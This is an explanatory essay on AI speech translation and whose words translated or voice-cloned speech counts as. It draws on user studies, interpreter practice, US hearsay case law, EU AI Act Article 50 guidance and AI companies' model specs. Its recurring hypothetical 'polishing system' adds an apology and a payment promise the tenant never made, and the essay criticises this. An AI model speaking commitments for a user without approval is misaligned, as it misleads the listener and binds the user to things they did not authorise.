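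Apologies and promises need a stricter test, because a person apologises or promises by saying so. The tenant has to agree to the apology, and it isn't enough that they would have apologised if they had thought of it. The system could ask them in Portuguese whether they want to apologise for the delay. If they say yes, the apology is theirs even though the software suggested it, just as it would be if a friend had suggested it.

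### Why the speaker can't apply the test alone

All of this depends on what the tenant would say about an English sentence they can't read. They know what they meant but can't compare it with the English. Even people who know some English find it easier to recognise a bad sentence than to write a better one.

Xiao, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Human Agency, Attending to Its Cost*, tested three ways of giving speakers some control over a translation. They paired 45 recent Chinese immigrants to the United States with 45 native English speakers for half-hour typed conversations about choosing a home. The immigrants, who rated their own English at about 4.6 out of 7, wrote in Mandarin and saw the English translation of each message. One group could mark each translation with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which their partner also saw. Another group could edit the English before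 sending it, and a third could edit it with the help of two paraphrases from a language model.

People who could edit felt more in control of what their messages conveyed. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control at 5.95 without the paraphrases and 6.13 with them, compared with 4.34 for those who could only mark the translations. Their partners didn't notice a difference. After the conversation, both people ranked five considerations, such as cost and local schools, by how much they should matter to the family looking for a home. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two rankings was 0.57 when the immigrant had marked translations, but only 0.34 and 0.33 in the two conditions where the immigrant had edited them.

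The editing groups also covered more topics, so they may have had less time for each. Xiao and colleagues suggest that working on the English took attention away from the discussion. With 45 pairs split three ways, the size of the gap is uncertain, but the result is a warning that people can gain control over their words and still be understood less well.

People can also feel in control of wording they didn't write. In messages that people edited with the paraphrases available, about 63% of the edited wording came from the language model, yet these people felt at least as much in control as those who edited alone. They had seen and accepted the wording, so it is reasonable to call it theirs, but their English was middling and they may have accepted some of it because it sounded right.

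A thumbs-down would show the landlord which sentence to doubt, which a label for the whole call can't do. But the tenant would need to know that "won't" is wrong to mark it. Unlike the tenant, every immigrant in the experiment could read at least some English.

### When readers can see the original

Reading both versions doesn't guarantee a sound judgement either. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, saw an English text beside what they believed was the same text after translation into Chinese and back. The researchers had prepared the output in advance. For one version, ChatGPT paraphrased the original to make it easy to read. For the other, a researcher put back content that the paraphrase had simplified or dropped.

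Some participants read simple stories and others read passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* whose sentences averaged 72 words. They rated the output's quality relative to the original on a seven-point scale.

| | Simple stories, easy version | Simple stories, faithful version | *Meditations*, easy version | *Meditations*, faithful version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content words shared with the original | 38% | 71% | 14% | 45% |
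| Average quality rating | 5.27 | 5.85 | 5.21 | 5.23 |

Readers preferred the faithful version of the stories. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* almost the same, although the easy one had lost far more of the original. Mao and colleagues call this an evaluability gap, meaning that people can see the source but can't tell what the output has kept.

A single rating can't show whether readers missed the losses or noticed them and accepted them for the sake of easier reading. The study also used only two texts of each kind, and the researchers tested the easy and faithful versions in different periods between 2023 and 2025. Still, these readers were well placed to notice losses, since both texts were in their own language and they were under no pressure to answer a landlord. "I can't pay before the tenth" is closer to the simple stories than to Marcus Aurelius, but a tenant's account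 of who agreed to repair what, and under which clause of the lease, may not be.

A system that shows the tenant a back-translation and asks "Is this OK?" may get a yes because the sentence reads well. It would work better to ask a more specific question, such as "In the English version, you promise to pay on the tenth. Did you mean to promise that?" Mao and colleagues suggest testing interfaces that point out omissions and simplifications. These could catch the changes the polishing system makes on purpose. They would help less with the faulty system, because software that could detect that it had turned "can't" into "won't" would presumably have written "can't". If the call can wait, a second program might catch the mistake by translating "I won't pay" back into "Não vou pagar", which the tenant would reject at once.

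Mao and colleagues also worry about how developers train these systems. If developers ask people which translation they prefer overall, and those people can't see what is missing, training will tend to reward text that reads smoothly but drops content. A company could end up with something like the polishing system without intending to build one.

### Interpreters who intervene

When the speaker can't check a change, the system has to decide whether to make it and whether to tell anyone. In *Toward Machine Interpreting*, Sperber, de Seyssel and colleagues at Apple (2025) argue that translation software is too static, and list what good interpreters do that it mostly doesn't. For example, interpreters correct a speaker who says "million" but obviously means "billion", replace "Break a leg!" with an expression the audience will understand, and admit when they aren't sure what they heard.

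Their list draws mainly on conference interpreting, where the interpreter has more freedom than in court. At a conference, an interpreter may silently correct an obvious slip, partly because listeners would otherwise blame the interpreter for it. The interpreter may also tone down a rude remark that the speaker immediately regrets, but must leave anything deliberate unchanged, including rudeness, bad arguments and lies.

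The general rule, as Sperber and colleagues put it, is to say what the speaker would have said if they were fluent in the listener's language. It is similar to the endorsement test but permits more. A tenant who was fluent in English might well have apologised, since people in England often apologise for things much less serious than late rent, so the makers of the polishing system could use the rule to defend its output.

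The rule should apply only when the difference between the languages is the reason for the change. Portuguese speakers talk about a *tostão* where English speakers talk about a penny, so a translator has to decide how to render the coin. But Portuguese has a word for "sorry", and the tenant didn't use it. Customs differ in how much apology people expect, so "I'm afraid I can't" is a borderline case, but it commits the tenant to nothing. "I apologise and will pay on the tenth" contains a promise that the landlord can hold the tenant to.

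### Which changes to announce

Sperber and colleagues ask, but don't answer, whether people would accept silent corrections from a machine as they do from a person, or would want to see them on the screen. A workable answer is to signal a change separately when the speaker hasn't approved it and the listener might act differently if they knew about it. The general notice that a machine is translating can cover all other changes.

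By this standard, the system can drop an "um" or swap an idiom without comment. It can probably also add a greeting. Conference interpreters sometimes open with a "ladies and gentlemen" that the speaker never said, so that listeners know their headphones are working. Converting an amount of money needs a signal, because a landlord who hears only pounds won't know that the tenant named a sum in euros. Giving both figures would be enough.

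When the system corrects a slip in a date, a name or an amount, it nearly always needs to signal the change. It could say in its own voice, "The caller said April and may mean May", so that the landlord can ask. If the system is confident and the detail is trivial, a small mark in the caption would be enough. An explanation needs a signal for a different reason. If the system explains in the tenant's voice what a *tostão* is, the landlord may wonder why the tenant is explaining history during a call about rent.

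Interpreters also leave things out to save time. Those who wait for the speaker to finish aim for about three quarters of the original length, and those who speak at the same time may turn "spin dryer, cooker, and vacuum cleaner" into "electrical appliances". This matters little at a conference, but a tenant listing what has stopped working in the flat needs the landlord to hear "cooker". If the system has to shorten such a list, it should signal the omission or show the whole list on the screen.

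Interpreters need to be most careful when they aren't sure what they heard, and Sperber and colleagues describe a series of steps for this. They simplify or generalise minor details. If an important detail is unclear, they ask the speaker when possible and otherwise admit that they missed something. If this keeps happening, they warn the audience or refuse to go on until conditions improve.

The first of those steps is risky on the tenant's call. If the system can't tell *dez* from *três* and says "I can't pay until later in the month", it hides its uncertainty by making the tenant sound vague, and the landlord may think the tenant is avoiding a commitment. The date is important, so the system should ask the tenant. If it tells the landlord it is unsure, it has to call itself something other than "I", as interpreters do, because "I may have said the tenth" would make the tenant sound confused.

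Softening a remark is the only change that signalling can't make acceptable. If the system told a landlord, "The caller said something rude, which has been softened," the landlord would imagine something worse than what the tenant said. The system can't detect that a speaker regrets a remark unless the speaker takes it back, and then it can translate both the remark and the retraction. There is little alternative if it has already started speaking the translation.

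### When a court asks whose words they were

American courts have had to decide whether an interpreter's words count as the speaker's own, usually because a police officer or border agent wants to repeat them at a trial. Under the hearsay rule, a witness generally can't repeat a statement made outside court to prove that it is true. Statements by the opposing party are an exception, so a landlord suing a tenant can tell the court what the tenant said. If the landlord heard it only from an interpreter, the court has to decide whether the interpreter's words count as the tenant's.

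Many courts have treated the interpreter as a mere "language conduit" and therefore counted the words as the speaker's own. The leading case is *United States v. Nazemian*, decided in 1991 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. An undercover drug agent had met the defendant several times in Paris and talked to her through an interpreter. At the trial, the agent repeated what she had said, although he had understood only the interpreter, who didn't testify. The interpreter was a friend of the agent's informant, according to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Garcia*.

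The judges refused to lay down a fixed rule. Courts should ask case by case "whether the translated statements fairly should be considered the statements of the speaker". Bolton (2024), in *United States v. Lucas-Hernandez*, a later opinion of the same court, sets out the four factors they gave for deciding this:

- who provided the interpreter
- whether the interpreter had a reason to misrepresent the speaker
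- how well trained the interpreter was, and how well they knew both languages
- whether what people did afterwards fitted the translation

In *Nazemian*, the court treated the interpreter's words as the defendant's. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later noted that this interpreter had worked at many meetings without communication problems, and that the defendant hadn't objected at her trial.

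The first factor, who supplied the interpreter, doesn't decide a case alone. The government supplied Khan's interpreter, but the Ninth Circuit (2024) noted that he pointed to no specific evidence of bias. Skill has received more attention. Lucas-Hernandez answered questions in Spanish from a border agent who had taken a two-month course and admitted that he couldn't hold a conversation in the language. Bolton held that the four factors apply to someone like this agent too, and that checking such a person's competence is "even more critical" than checking a formal interpreter's. The conviction stood because there was plenty of other evidence.

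The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Florida, took a different view in 2013. Manoucheka Charles, who spoke Haitian Creole and no English, arrived at Miami airport with an altered travel document. An officer questioned her through a telephone interpreter and later told the jury that, according to the interpreter, Charles had noticed on the plane that the document "was illegal because it didn't fit her profile". This was the only evidence that she knew about the forgery, and the interpreter never came to court.

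In *United States v. Charles*, Barkett (2013) wrote for the court that Charles's statements in Creole and the interpreter's statements in English "are not one and the same". Interpreters convey concepts, and languages don't match word for word. Nobody could ask the interpreter which Creole word had become "illegal", or whether it might have meant something milder. The US Constitution gives criminal defendants the right to question the witnesses against them, and Barkett counted the interpreter as one of those witnesses.

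She thought the *Nazemian* factors missed the point. They may show that an interpreter is reliable, but a reliable interpreter is still the person who spoke the English words. She relied partly on a Supreme Court case about a laboratory analyst who, according to the state court, had merely copied down a number from a machine. Even he had to be available for questioning. (Charles lost all the same. She hadn't raised this objection at her trial, and the law had been too unsettled for the mistake to count as plain.)

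### The tenant's three sentences in court

Suppose the landlord sues over the rent and tells the court what came out of the phone. The right to question witnesses wouldn't apply in a civil case, but the two courts' reasoning about whose words they are can still be tested on the tenant's sentence.

Under *Nazemian*, "I can't pay before the tenth" would almost certainly count as the tenant's own statement. The landlord's case would be stronger if the tenant had chosen the software, if the software was known to be good, and if the tenant then paid late.

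Worryingly, "I won't pay before the tenth" might well count too. The faulty system has no motive to mislead, and it may translate well on the whole. The fourth factor would normally offer the best chance of catching a mistake, but it fails here because a tenant who can't pay before the tenth and one who refuses to will both pay after it, so their actions fit either sentence.

The polished sentence should do worse, because the system's makers tuned it to keep calls pleasant, which comes close to a motive to distort. If the tenant pays on the twelfth, a court could take the mismatch with "will pay on the tenth" as a sign that the translation was wrong. But the landlord would say that the tenant broke a promise, and the court can't use the fourth factor to choose between the two explanations.

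On Barkett's reasoning, none of the three English sentences is the tenant's, including the accurate one. The tenant said "Não consigo pagar antes do dia dez", and somebody would have to explain how that became "won't". This reasoning gets closer to the real problem because it sends the court back to the Portuguese. But it would be a poor rule for everyday conversation, because the landlord and tenant could hardly agree on anything if the landlord could never treat an English sentence as the tenant's.

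Barkett also discusses an older theory that handles the polished sentence better. Some courts have treated the interpreter as the speaker's agent, someone with authority to speak for them. In Goffman's terms, the interpreter may be the author of the English words while the speaker remains the principal. This theory depends on what the speaker authorised. The tenant authorised a translation, and a mistranslated verb is at least a failed attempt to provide one. Nobody authorised the system to make promises, so the polished sentence, which made one, falls outside its authority.

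All of these cases involved human interpreters, and US courts haven't settled whether a machine can make a statement in the legal sense. According to *Is Google Translate Inadmissible Hearsay?* (Sestile, 2025), an Irish court has ruled that evidence from Google Translate is hearsay, but American law probably wouldn't treat it that way. If the software can't make a statement, there is no second speaker in Barkett's sense, and nobody to question about "won't" except perhaps an engineer who didn't hear the call.

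Judges can still reject a machine translation for other reasons. *Magistrate Judge* (Mealey's, September 2026) reported that a federal magistrate judge in Tampa had refused to accept a translated text message in a contract dispute. The man who sent the message had also translated it, relying on AI. He could presumably have said what he meant, but he had an obvious interest in how it was translated.

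Courts are more comfortable with a translation when someone can compare it with the original. In a later case, the Eleventh Circuit allowed translated transcripts of phone calls without the translator's testimony, because an agent had listened to the recordings and found the English substantially accurate, and a participant in the calls had vouched for the transcripts. Both testified. A bilingual witness could check the translation for the tenant in a few minutes if a recording contained both *não consigo* and "won't". A recording from Teams or Meet would have only the Portuguese, so the court would have to rely on the landlord's memory for the English.

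## What the law requires of translated and cloned speech

A court decides whose words an interpreter spoke only after something has gone wrong. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has also set rules on what listeners should learn at the time of the speech.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) refer to translation, which Article 50 itself doesn't mention. The Commission approved their content on 20 July. Formal adoption was to follow once every language version was ready, according to *EU AI Act Article 50 and AI Translation*, a customer guide from the translation company Lara Translate. The Guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

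The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses the system and decides what to use it for, but people who use it for purely personal purposes don't count. When a company holds a Teams meeting with translation, Microsoft is the provider and the company is the deployer. Three of the duties in Article 50 matter here:

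- Providers must make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless it is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect them.
- Deployers must disclose deep fakes, and some published text, in a way that people can see or hear.

Suppose the tenant's flat is in Dublin, so that EU law applies to the call about the rent.

### Translation tools and agents

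The European Commission limits the duty to reveal an interactive AI to systems that have a genuine two-way exchange with a person, and it names "automated translation or transcription tools" among those outside the duty. A translated call between a tenant and a landlord is therefore not covered, because the landlord is talking to the tenant, even while listening to a machine.

AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating contracts, do fall under this duty. They must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. The polishing system is hard to classify because its makers offer it as a translator, but it does some negotiating, unasked, when it promises payment on the tenth.

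A careful translation system might also come under the duty. If it tells the landlord in its own voice, "The caller said April and may mean May", and then responds to the landlord's answer, it is itself conversing with the landlord. It would then have to identify itself, as interpreters do.

For systems that do interact with people, the Commission recommends a spoken statement at the start of a voice conversation and, where appropriate, reminders in longer ones. Neither a tone nor an imperceptible watermark is enough by itself. One prominent notice will usually do, partly because people stop noticing repeated ones ("banner blindness"), but the Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as legal advice or complaints. A rent dispute is similar to these, so a translation company could sensibly follow this advice even though the duty doesn't cover its product.

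### Marks that only software can read

The marking duty has exceptions for standard editing and for systems that don't substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission's examples of what these exceptions cover include spelling corrections, minor stylistic polishing, transcriptions, AI translations of text, and speech aids that let people with disabilities communicate, including "customized neural voices". Summaries must be marked, as must rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning.

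If the tenant emails the landlord through translation software, a faithful translation, "I can't pay before the tenth", therefore needs no mark. The polished version, with its added apology and promise, does need one. The faulty version, which turns "can't" into "won't", is harder to classify. The error changes the meaning substantially, and the Commission's test has no exception for accidental changes. But no provider could mark only its mistranslations, because it doesn't know which ones they are.

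The rule on translated text changed late. In its May draft, the European Commission (2026) put AI translations of text among the changes that need a mark. The final version moved them to the exempt list and left summaries where they were. Some lawyers seem to have missed this. Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary from August, still describes translations as not exempt, along with blurring faces and colouring black-and-white pictures. The final Guidelines exempt all three. (One row earlier, the same summary correctly treats the two kinds of picture editing as exempt.)

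The Commission lists "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice" among the outputs that need a mark, and a faithful translation in a clone of the tenant's voice fits those words exactly. A provider could object that the list is meant for changes of meaning and that a faithful translation makes none, which is the reason the Commission gives for exempting speech aids. But the Commission's exemption for translations mentions only text, and its exemption for voices mentions only assistive technology. A provider should therefore assume that it has to mark the tenant's cloned English, even though a banked voice could speak the same sentence unmarked. The Guidelines give no example of a translation in a generic voice, but that is synthetic audio too, so marking it is safer.

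A further exemption covers real-time content that people consume immediately and nobody records, stores or passes on. Live translation might fit that description, but the final Guidelines also require that marking not be technically feasible and that the people exposed know the content is AI-generated, for instance from a notice at the start of the session. The May draft didn't include the condition about technical feasibility.

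Google already watermarks all the audio its models generate, so it would struggle to argue that marking isn't feasible. A smaller company couldn't cite its limited resources, because the Commission judges feasibility by the available technology. If a provider did qualify, it would have to make sure the landlord knew about the AI, which would help the landlord during the call more than any watermark.

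### Is a faithful translation in a cloned voice a deep fake?

The landlord can't hear a watermark, so the duty to disclose deep fakes matters more on the call. The Act defines a deep fake as audio, video or an image that AI has made or altered, that resembles somebody or something that exists, and that "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". The European Commission breaks this definition into four criteria, and the content has to meet all of them.

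The content must closely resemble an "existing" person, object, place, entity or event. A good clone of the tenant's voice does, because the Commission counts a voice among a person's characteristics. The Commission also interprets "existing" broadly enough to include a person who could plausibly exist, so a realistic preset voice might qualify too. A company therefore can't be sure of avoiding the duty by replacing the clone with a generic voice that the landlord will take for the tenant's.

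The fourth criterion, false appearance, is the difficult one. Content is authentic if it is what it purports to be in its source or how it was made, and truthful if what it represents is correct. "I can't pay before the tenth" is truthful, because the tenant can't, but it isn't authentic, because the landlord seems to hear the tenant speak English and the tenant never spoke that sentence. The definition says "authentic or truthful", so a false appearance of authenticity should be enough, even if nobody intended to deceive the landlord.

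The Commission also wants deployers to consider the context and what the audience expects. If colleagues meet every week and all know that Teams translates one member's Portuguese into English, none of them will think the English is her own, and her cloned voice probably isn't a deep fake. The same voice probably is a deep fake on an unannounced call to a stranger. If deployers can foresee that the audience will include children, older people or people who know little about AI, the voice may count as a deep fake even if it would mislead only those listeners and not the average one.

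A company could argue that its "Translated by AI" label prevents any false appearance, so its calls aren't deep fakes and the duty to label them doesn't apply. Removing the label on that basis would be unwise, because the argument depends on it.

None of the Commission's examples involves a real person's speech translated faithfully in a copy of their own voice. Several come fairly close:

| Example in the Guidelines | Deep fake? |
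|---|---|
| Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's presenters and a guest discussing the news | Yes |
| A realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating employees | Yes |
| Cloned voices for fictional characters, with no deception about who is narrating | No |
| A radio broadcast with adjusted volume and less noise, but the same words and way of speaking | No |

The chief executive presumably approved the message, so something can evidently be a deep fake even if the speaker consented to it. The radio example supports the same conclusion, because a translation replaces every word the speaker said. I think a listener who has no other way of knowing about the translation is hearing a deep fake, though a court could disagree.

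The Code of Practice that accompanies the Guidelines also has an example close to this case. According to the law firm Philip Lee, one suggested use of the EU's new "AI" icon is to place it after the words "voices generated with" on a deep-fake video. That label would suit a dubbed interview, but the example doesn't settle whether a faithful dub is a deep fake.

The radio example also raises the question of whether accent conversion requires a notice, since the software Kumar's employer uses keeps his words but changes his way of speaking. The employer could argue that this is one of the "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" that the Commission says may matter little to whether content seems authentic. The Guidelines don't mention accents, so European customers of such call centres can't yet be sure of getting a notice.

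### Who has to tell the landlord

Even if the tenant's call is a deep fake, the tenant doesn't have to disclose it, because the duty falls on deployers and a private person asking for more time to pay the rent isn't one. The European Commission applies this exclusion even to people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media. In *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, writing about the draft in June, Garina (2026) had thought that individuals might have to disclose public deep fakes on matters of public interest.

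The provider still has to add a machine-readable mark to the audio, but Article 50 does not require anyone to tell the landlord that the voice is a clone. But if the landlord uses software to answer in a clone of their own voice speaking Portuguese, they may have to tell the tenant, because the Commission treats any activity that regularly brings a person economic benefit as professional, and collecting rent seems to qualify.

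Not threatening tenants with fines for using a translator is reasonable, but the landlord will misunderstand the call in the same way whether or not the tenant is acting professionally. The provider is best placed to fix this because it can build the notice into the product. The Code of Practice encourages providers to offer a label that users can add (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*), but it leaves this optional.

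Under these rules, a European mayor who copied Eric Adams's automated calls would have to disclose the AI to the people who answered the phone, because public authorities are deployers. Telling reporters wouldn't be enough. The duty wouldn't apply to someone who dubbed a Traoré speech into English as a hobby, but it would apply to someone who regularly earned money from such videos and aimed them at viewers in the EU.

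The Commission exempts speech aids from marking but doesn't expressly exempt them from the rules on deep fakes, which leaves their use at work unclear. If an employee speaks to customers in a banked voice, the employer is the deployer and, on a very literal reading, might have to label the speech. However, the Commission lists "improving accessibility" among the changes that may be too minor to create a deep fake. When it revises the Guidelines, it should state plainly that this includes speech aids, because a compulsory notice can reveal a caller's disability.

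Where the duty applies, people must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools by the time they first encounter the content. A notice at the beginning isn't enough if the deployer can foresee that some people will join later. Orrick reports that, under the Code, audio should open with a short spoken disclaimer, with reminders at regular intervals if it is long or live. If there is a screen, it should carry a visual notice too. The Code is voluntary, but about 190 companies and organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission. Deployers who don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

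The disclosure rule is less strict for obviously fictional films. A studio that dubs one in clones of the actors' voices must still disclose the cloning, but it can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the film. The stricter rule applies to news and to works that are both informative and creative.

A deployer that labels a cloned voice must still follow the laws that protect people's voices and personal data. A company that announces "this is a cloned voice" could be breaking those laws if it cloned the voice without permission.

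### Published translations

Translated text that needs no hidden mark may still need a visible label. Deployers must disclose that text was generated or manipulated by AI if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as health, politics or consumer safety. The duty doesn't cover private correspondence, even for professional purposes, so it doesn't apply to the landlord's emails.

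The labelling duty doesn't apply if a person has properly reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. One of the European Commission's examples is a human-written article translated with AI support and then reviewed by a person, which implies that an unreviewed translation can need a label. The reviewer has to know the subject and examine the substance, not just check the spelling. The Commission doesn't say that the reviewer must know both languages, but it is hard to see how anyone could check a translation's substance otherwise.

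This exception no longer applies if AI makes a substantive change after an editor approves the text. A newspaper could therefore lose it without noticing, for example if its website automatically translates an approved English article into Portuguese. The newspaper could argue that translation isn't a substantive change, because the Commission treats it as a minor alteration when it discusses marking. A cautious newspaper would have somebody read the Portuguese version or would label it.

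The table applies the EU rules to the main cases, on the readings that seem most likely.

| Case | Mark for software | Notice that people can perceive |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant's email, faithfully translated | No | No |
| Tenant's email with an invented apology and promise | Yes | No |
| Tenant's private call, translated in a cloned voice | Yes | No |
| Landlord's replies, translated in a cloned voice | Yes | Yes, if the tenant would otherwise be misled |
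| Private call in a banked voice through a speech aid | No | No |
| City's automated calls in a clone of the mayor's voice | Yes | Yes |
| Public health notice, machine-translated and unreviewed | No | Yes |

All these duties now apply. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, but the duties to disclose deep fakes and interactive AI had no such delay. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that national authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies.

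### American rules on calls, bots and hospitals

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 50. Its closest federal rule on voices is in the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that this phrase covers AI-generated voices. A caller generally needs the other person's consent first, and the message must begin by identifying who is responsible for the call, but the rule doesn't require it to say that the voice is synthetic.

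The FCC was targeting robocalls. A few weeks earlier, a robocall imitating President Biden's voice had urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in a primary. Read literally, though, the law might also cover a tenant who calls a landlord's mobile phone through translation software. A landlord who gave the tenant the number has probably consented to the call, but a stranger called in the same way has not.

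In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers to disclose AI-generated calls, with an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use such technology to talk on the phone. The proposal won't bind callers unless the FCC adopts it as a final rule. The FCC's 2024 ruling is also less secure now, because the Supreme Court decided in June 2025 that trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's interpretation of this law.

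California has several narrower laws. Since 2019 it has banned using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The tenant's translator isn't a bot in this sense, because a person writes every message it translates. Since January 2025, automated calls that play a recorded message in an AI-generated voice have had to disclose that the voice is AI-generated. This rule would cover calls like Adams's but not a live conversation.

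California's AI Transparency Act is closer to the European marking duty. It requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer users a label that people can perceive. It doesn't cover text. Legislators postponed its start from January to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. The state has kept adding to its rules. *California's AI Warning to Broadcasters* (Skall, 2026) describes a "multi-level legal structure" that the state created this year.

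The American rule that bears most directly on mistranslation is a federal health care regulation that took effect in July 2024. It requires hospitals and other providers that receive federal health funding to have a qualified human translator review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original is complex or technical. The regulation defines machine translation as text-based, though it may include audio input or output. A 2025 executive order withdrew older federal guidance on serving people with limited English, but an executive order alone can't repeal a regulation.

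This rule requires a qualified translator to check the translation. A hospital that only labelled a patient's dosage instructions "Translated by AI" would break the rule.

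## Possible defaults for an AI system, tried on six cases

When a tenant makes a private call to a landlord through translation software, the law mostly lets the software's makers decide whether the landlord is told that software is translating. Much then depends on the default, which is what the system does unless the speaker, the listener or the operator (the organisation that runs the service) asks for something else. A tenant who never opens the settings gets the default on every call, and the landlord may have no way to change it.

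### Four rules

A programmer could build any of these:

1. Silence. The system says "I" for the speaker and adds no signal of mediation unless the speaker, the listener or the operator asks for one.
2. An opening notice. Before the first sentence, the system tells the listener, in the listener's language, what it is doing, and it tells anyone who joins later. After that it says "I" for the speaker without further marks. When it corrects, queries or leaves out something, it calls itself "the translation system".
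3. A constant signal. The system gives the same notice, and everything it produces also carries something the listener can perceive without special software, such as an obviously synthetic voice, the original speech underneath, a caption or a label on each message.
4. A graded signal. The system signals more when it changes more and when a mistake would cost more.

The fourth rule needs a scale. This one is simple enough to program:

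| What the system does | A mistake would be easy to put right | A mistake could affect money, housing, health or legal rights |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers words the speaker has read and approved | No signal | No signal |
| Changes the language, but should keep the content | Opening notice | Opening notice, constant signal and access to the original |
| Adds or drops content, or decides for itself what to say | Opening notice and a mark on each change | The same, and the speaker approves the change first |

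The row has to depend on the kind of job rather than on how far the output differs from the input, because a faulty system that turns "can't" into "won't" would miss the error and rate its own sentence as faithful.

Choosing the column is harder, because a chat about a parcel can turn into a quarrel about rent. The system could start in the left-hand column and move to the right-hand one for the rest of the call as soon as someone mentions a payment, a deadline, a medicine or a refusal. The switch would often come a little late, since the tenant's first risky sentence may be the one that triggers it. An operator that expects these topics can avoid the problem by starting in the right-hand column, as a letting agency should.

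Unlike the simpler rules, a graded signal may also lead listeners who know that the system marks some sentences to assume that the unmarked ones have been checked.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have published

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, sorts instructions into levels that determine who can override what. No instruction can override a root rule, and only OpenAI can change a system rule. Below those come instructions from developers, who build products on the model, and then from users. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, but a model can drop a guideline because the context suggests it.

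"Do not lie" is a user-level default. It forbids the model from misleading "the user, developer, or third parties", and if the tenant is the user, the landlord is a third party. Deliberately withholding information also counts as lying, but only when the information would materially change "the user's understanding of the truth". So a false statement to the landlord clearly breaks the rule, but failing to mention that a machine is involved breaks it only on a broad reading.

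An explicit instruction can override even the ban on false statements. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells a bot called Fred to hide that it is based on the model GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred". This answer still discloses that Fred is a bot. The example doesn't cover what the model should do if the developer wants Fred to pass as human.

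OpenAI's usage policies, which bind the people who build with its models, fill part of that gap. ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Deceptive AI Personas and Impersonation*, a summary by a site that tracks companies' terms, reports that the policies forbid systems that deny being AI when users sincerely ask, and forbid impersonating real people in ways that could mislead. A clause quoted by ConductAtlas (2026) prohibits creating "false impressions of yourself or others". Read strictly, "yourself" could cover a tenant whose clone appears to speak English, but the clause gives fake profiles and misinformation as examples, so it probably isn't meant to cover honest translation.

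When a user asks for an argument for limiting buildings to three storeys, the 2025 *Model Spec* has the model write one. The model isn't lying if it doesn't hold that opinion. One can infer that an email it drafts about a broken boiler also expresses the sender's position and not its own, but this doesn't settle whether the reader should know who chose the wording.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents five underlying values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the order of authority fundamentally unchanged.

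One passage he quotes from the new edition closely fits the polishing system. It allows a model to point out that a user may later regret an angry email. But if the model expects the user to come round to some choice, it mustn't act as though the user had already made it. In the tenant's call, the system could therefore ask whether the tenant wants to apologise, but it couldn't apologise on the tenant's behalf just because most people would.

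According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models emphasises character and virtue, whereas OpenAI emphasises rules of action. Honesty as a character trait is a good guide to what a system shouldn't tell the landlord, but it is less useful for deciding whether a caption should stay on the screen. Honest human interpreters announce themselves once and then say "I" when speaking for someone, so an emphasis on character might favour an opening notice, though this inference is based on interpreters' practice and not on Anthropic's text.

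Rules for a model can't ensure notice by themselves. OpenAI points out that when developers build on its models, the model lacks information about how its output relates to what the end user sees. A model may return "I can't pay before the tenth" without any indication that another program will say it in the tenant's voice. The developer therefore has to build the notice into the product.

### What the listener may still get wrong

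In every case in the table, the system keeps the speaker's meaning, so the remaining mistakes are about how the words were produced. The graded column assumes that something important is at stake.

| Case | Silence | Opening notice | Constant signal | Graded signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live translated call, generic voice | The caller speaks English in this voice | The same, if the listener misses or forgets the notice | Little | Little |
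| Live translated call, cloned voice | The caller speaks English, and the familiar voice proves who is calling | The same, if the listener misses or forgets the notice | Every change of feeling in the voice is the caller's | As for a constant signal |
| Translated text message | The sender writes English | The same, for someone who sees only a later message | Little | Little |
| Email reworded for tone and approved by the sender | The sender found this tone unaided | The sender may have contributed very little | As for an opening notice | As for silence |
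| Speech aid, with words the user approved | The caller is speaking aloud | A program may have chosen the words | The same, throughout the call | The caller is speaking aloud |
| Agent phoning a business | A person is calling | The user has approved everything the agent agrees to | As for an opening notice | Little |

### The translated call, in two voices

With a generic voice, a notice has little downside for the tenant. It takes a few seconds and reveals that the tenant is speaking Portuguese, which the landlord will eventually learn anyway. A constant signal adds almost no burden, because the voice itself can serve as the signal once the notice has explained it. If the landlord might mistake a natural-sounding stock voice for the tenant's, the system can play the original speech quietly underneath.

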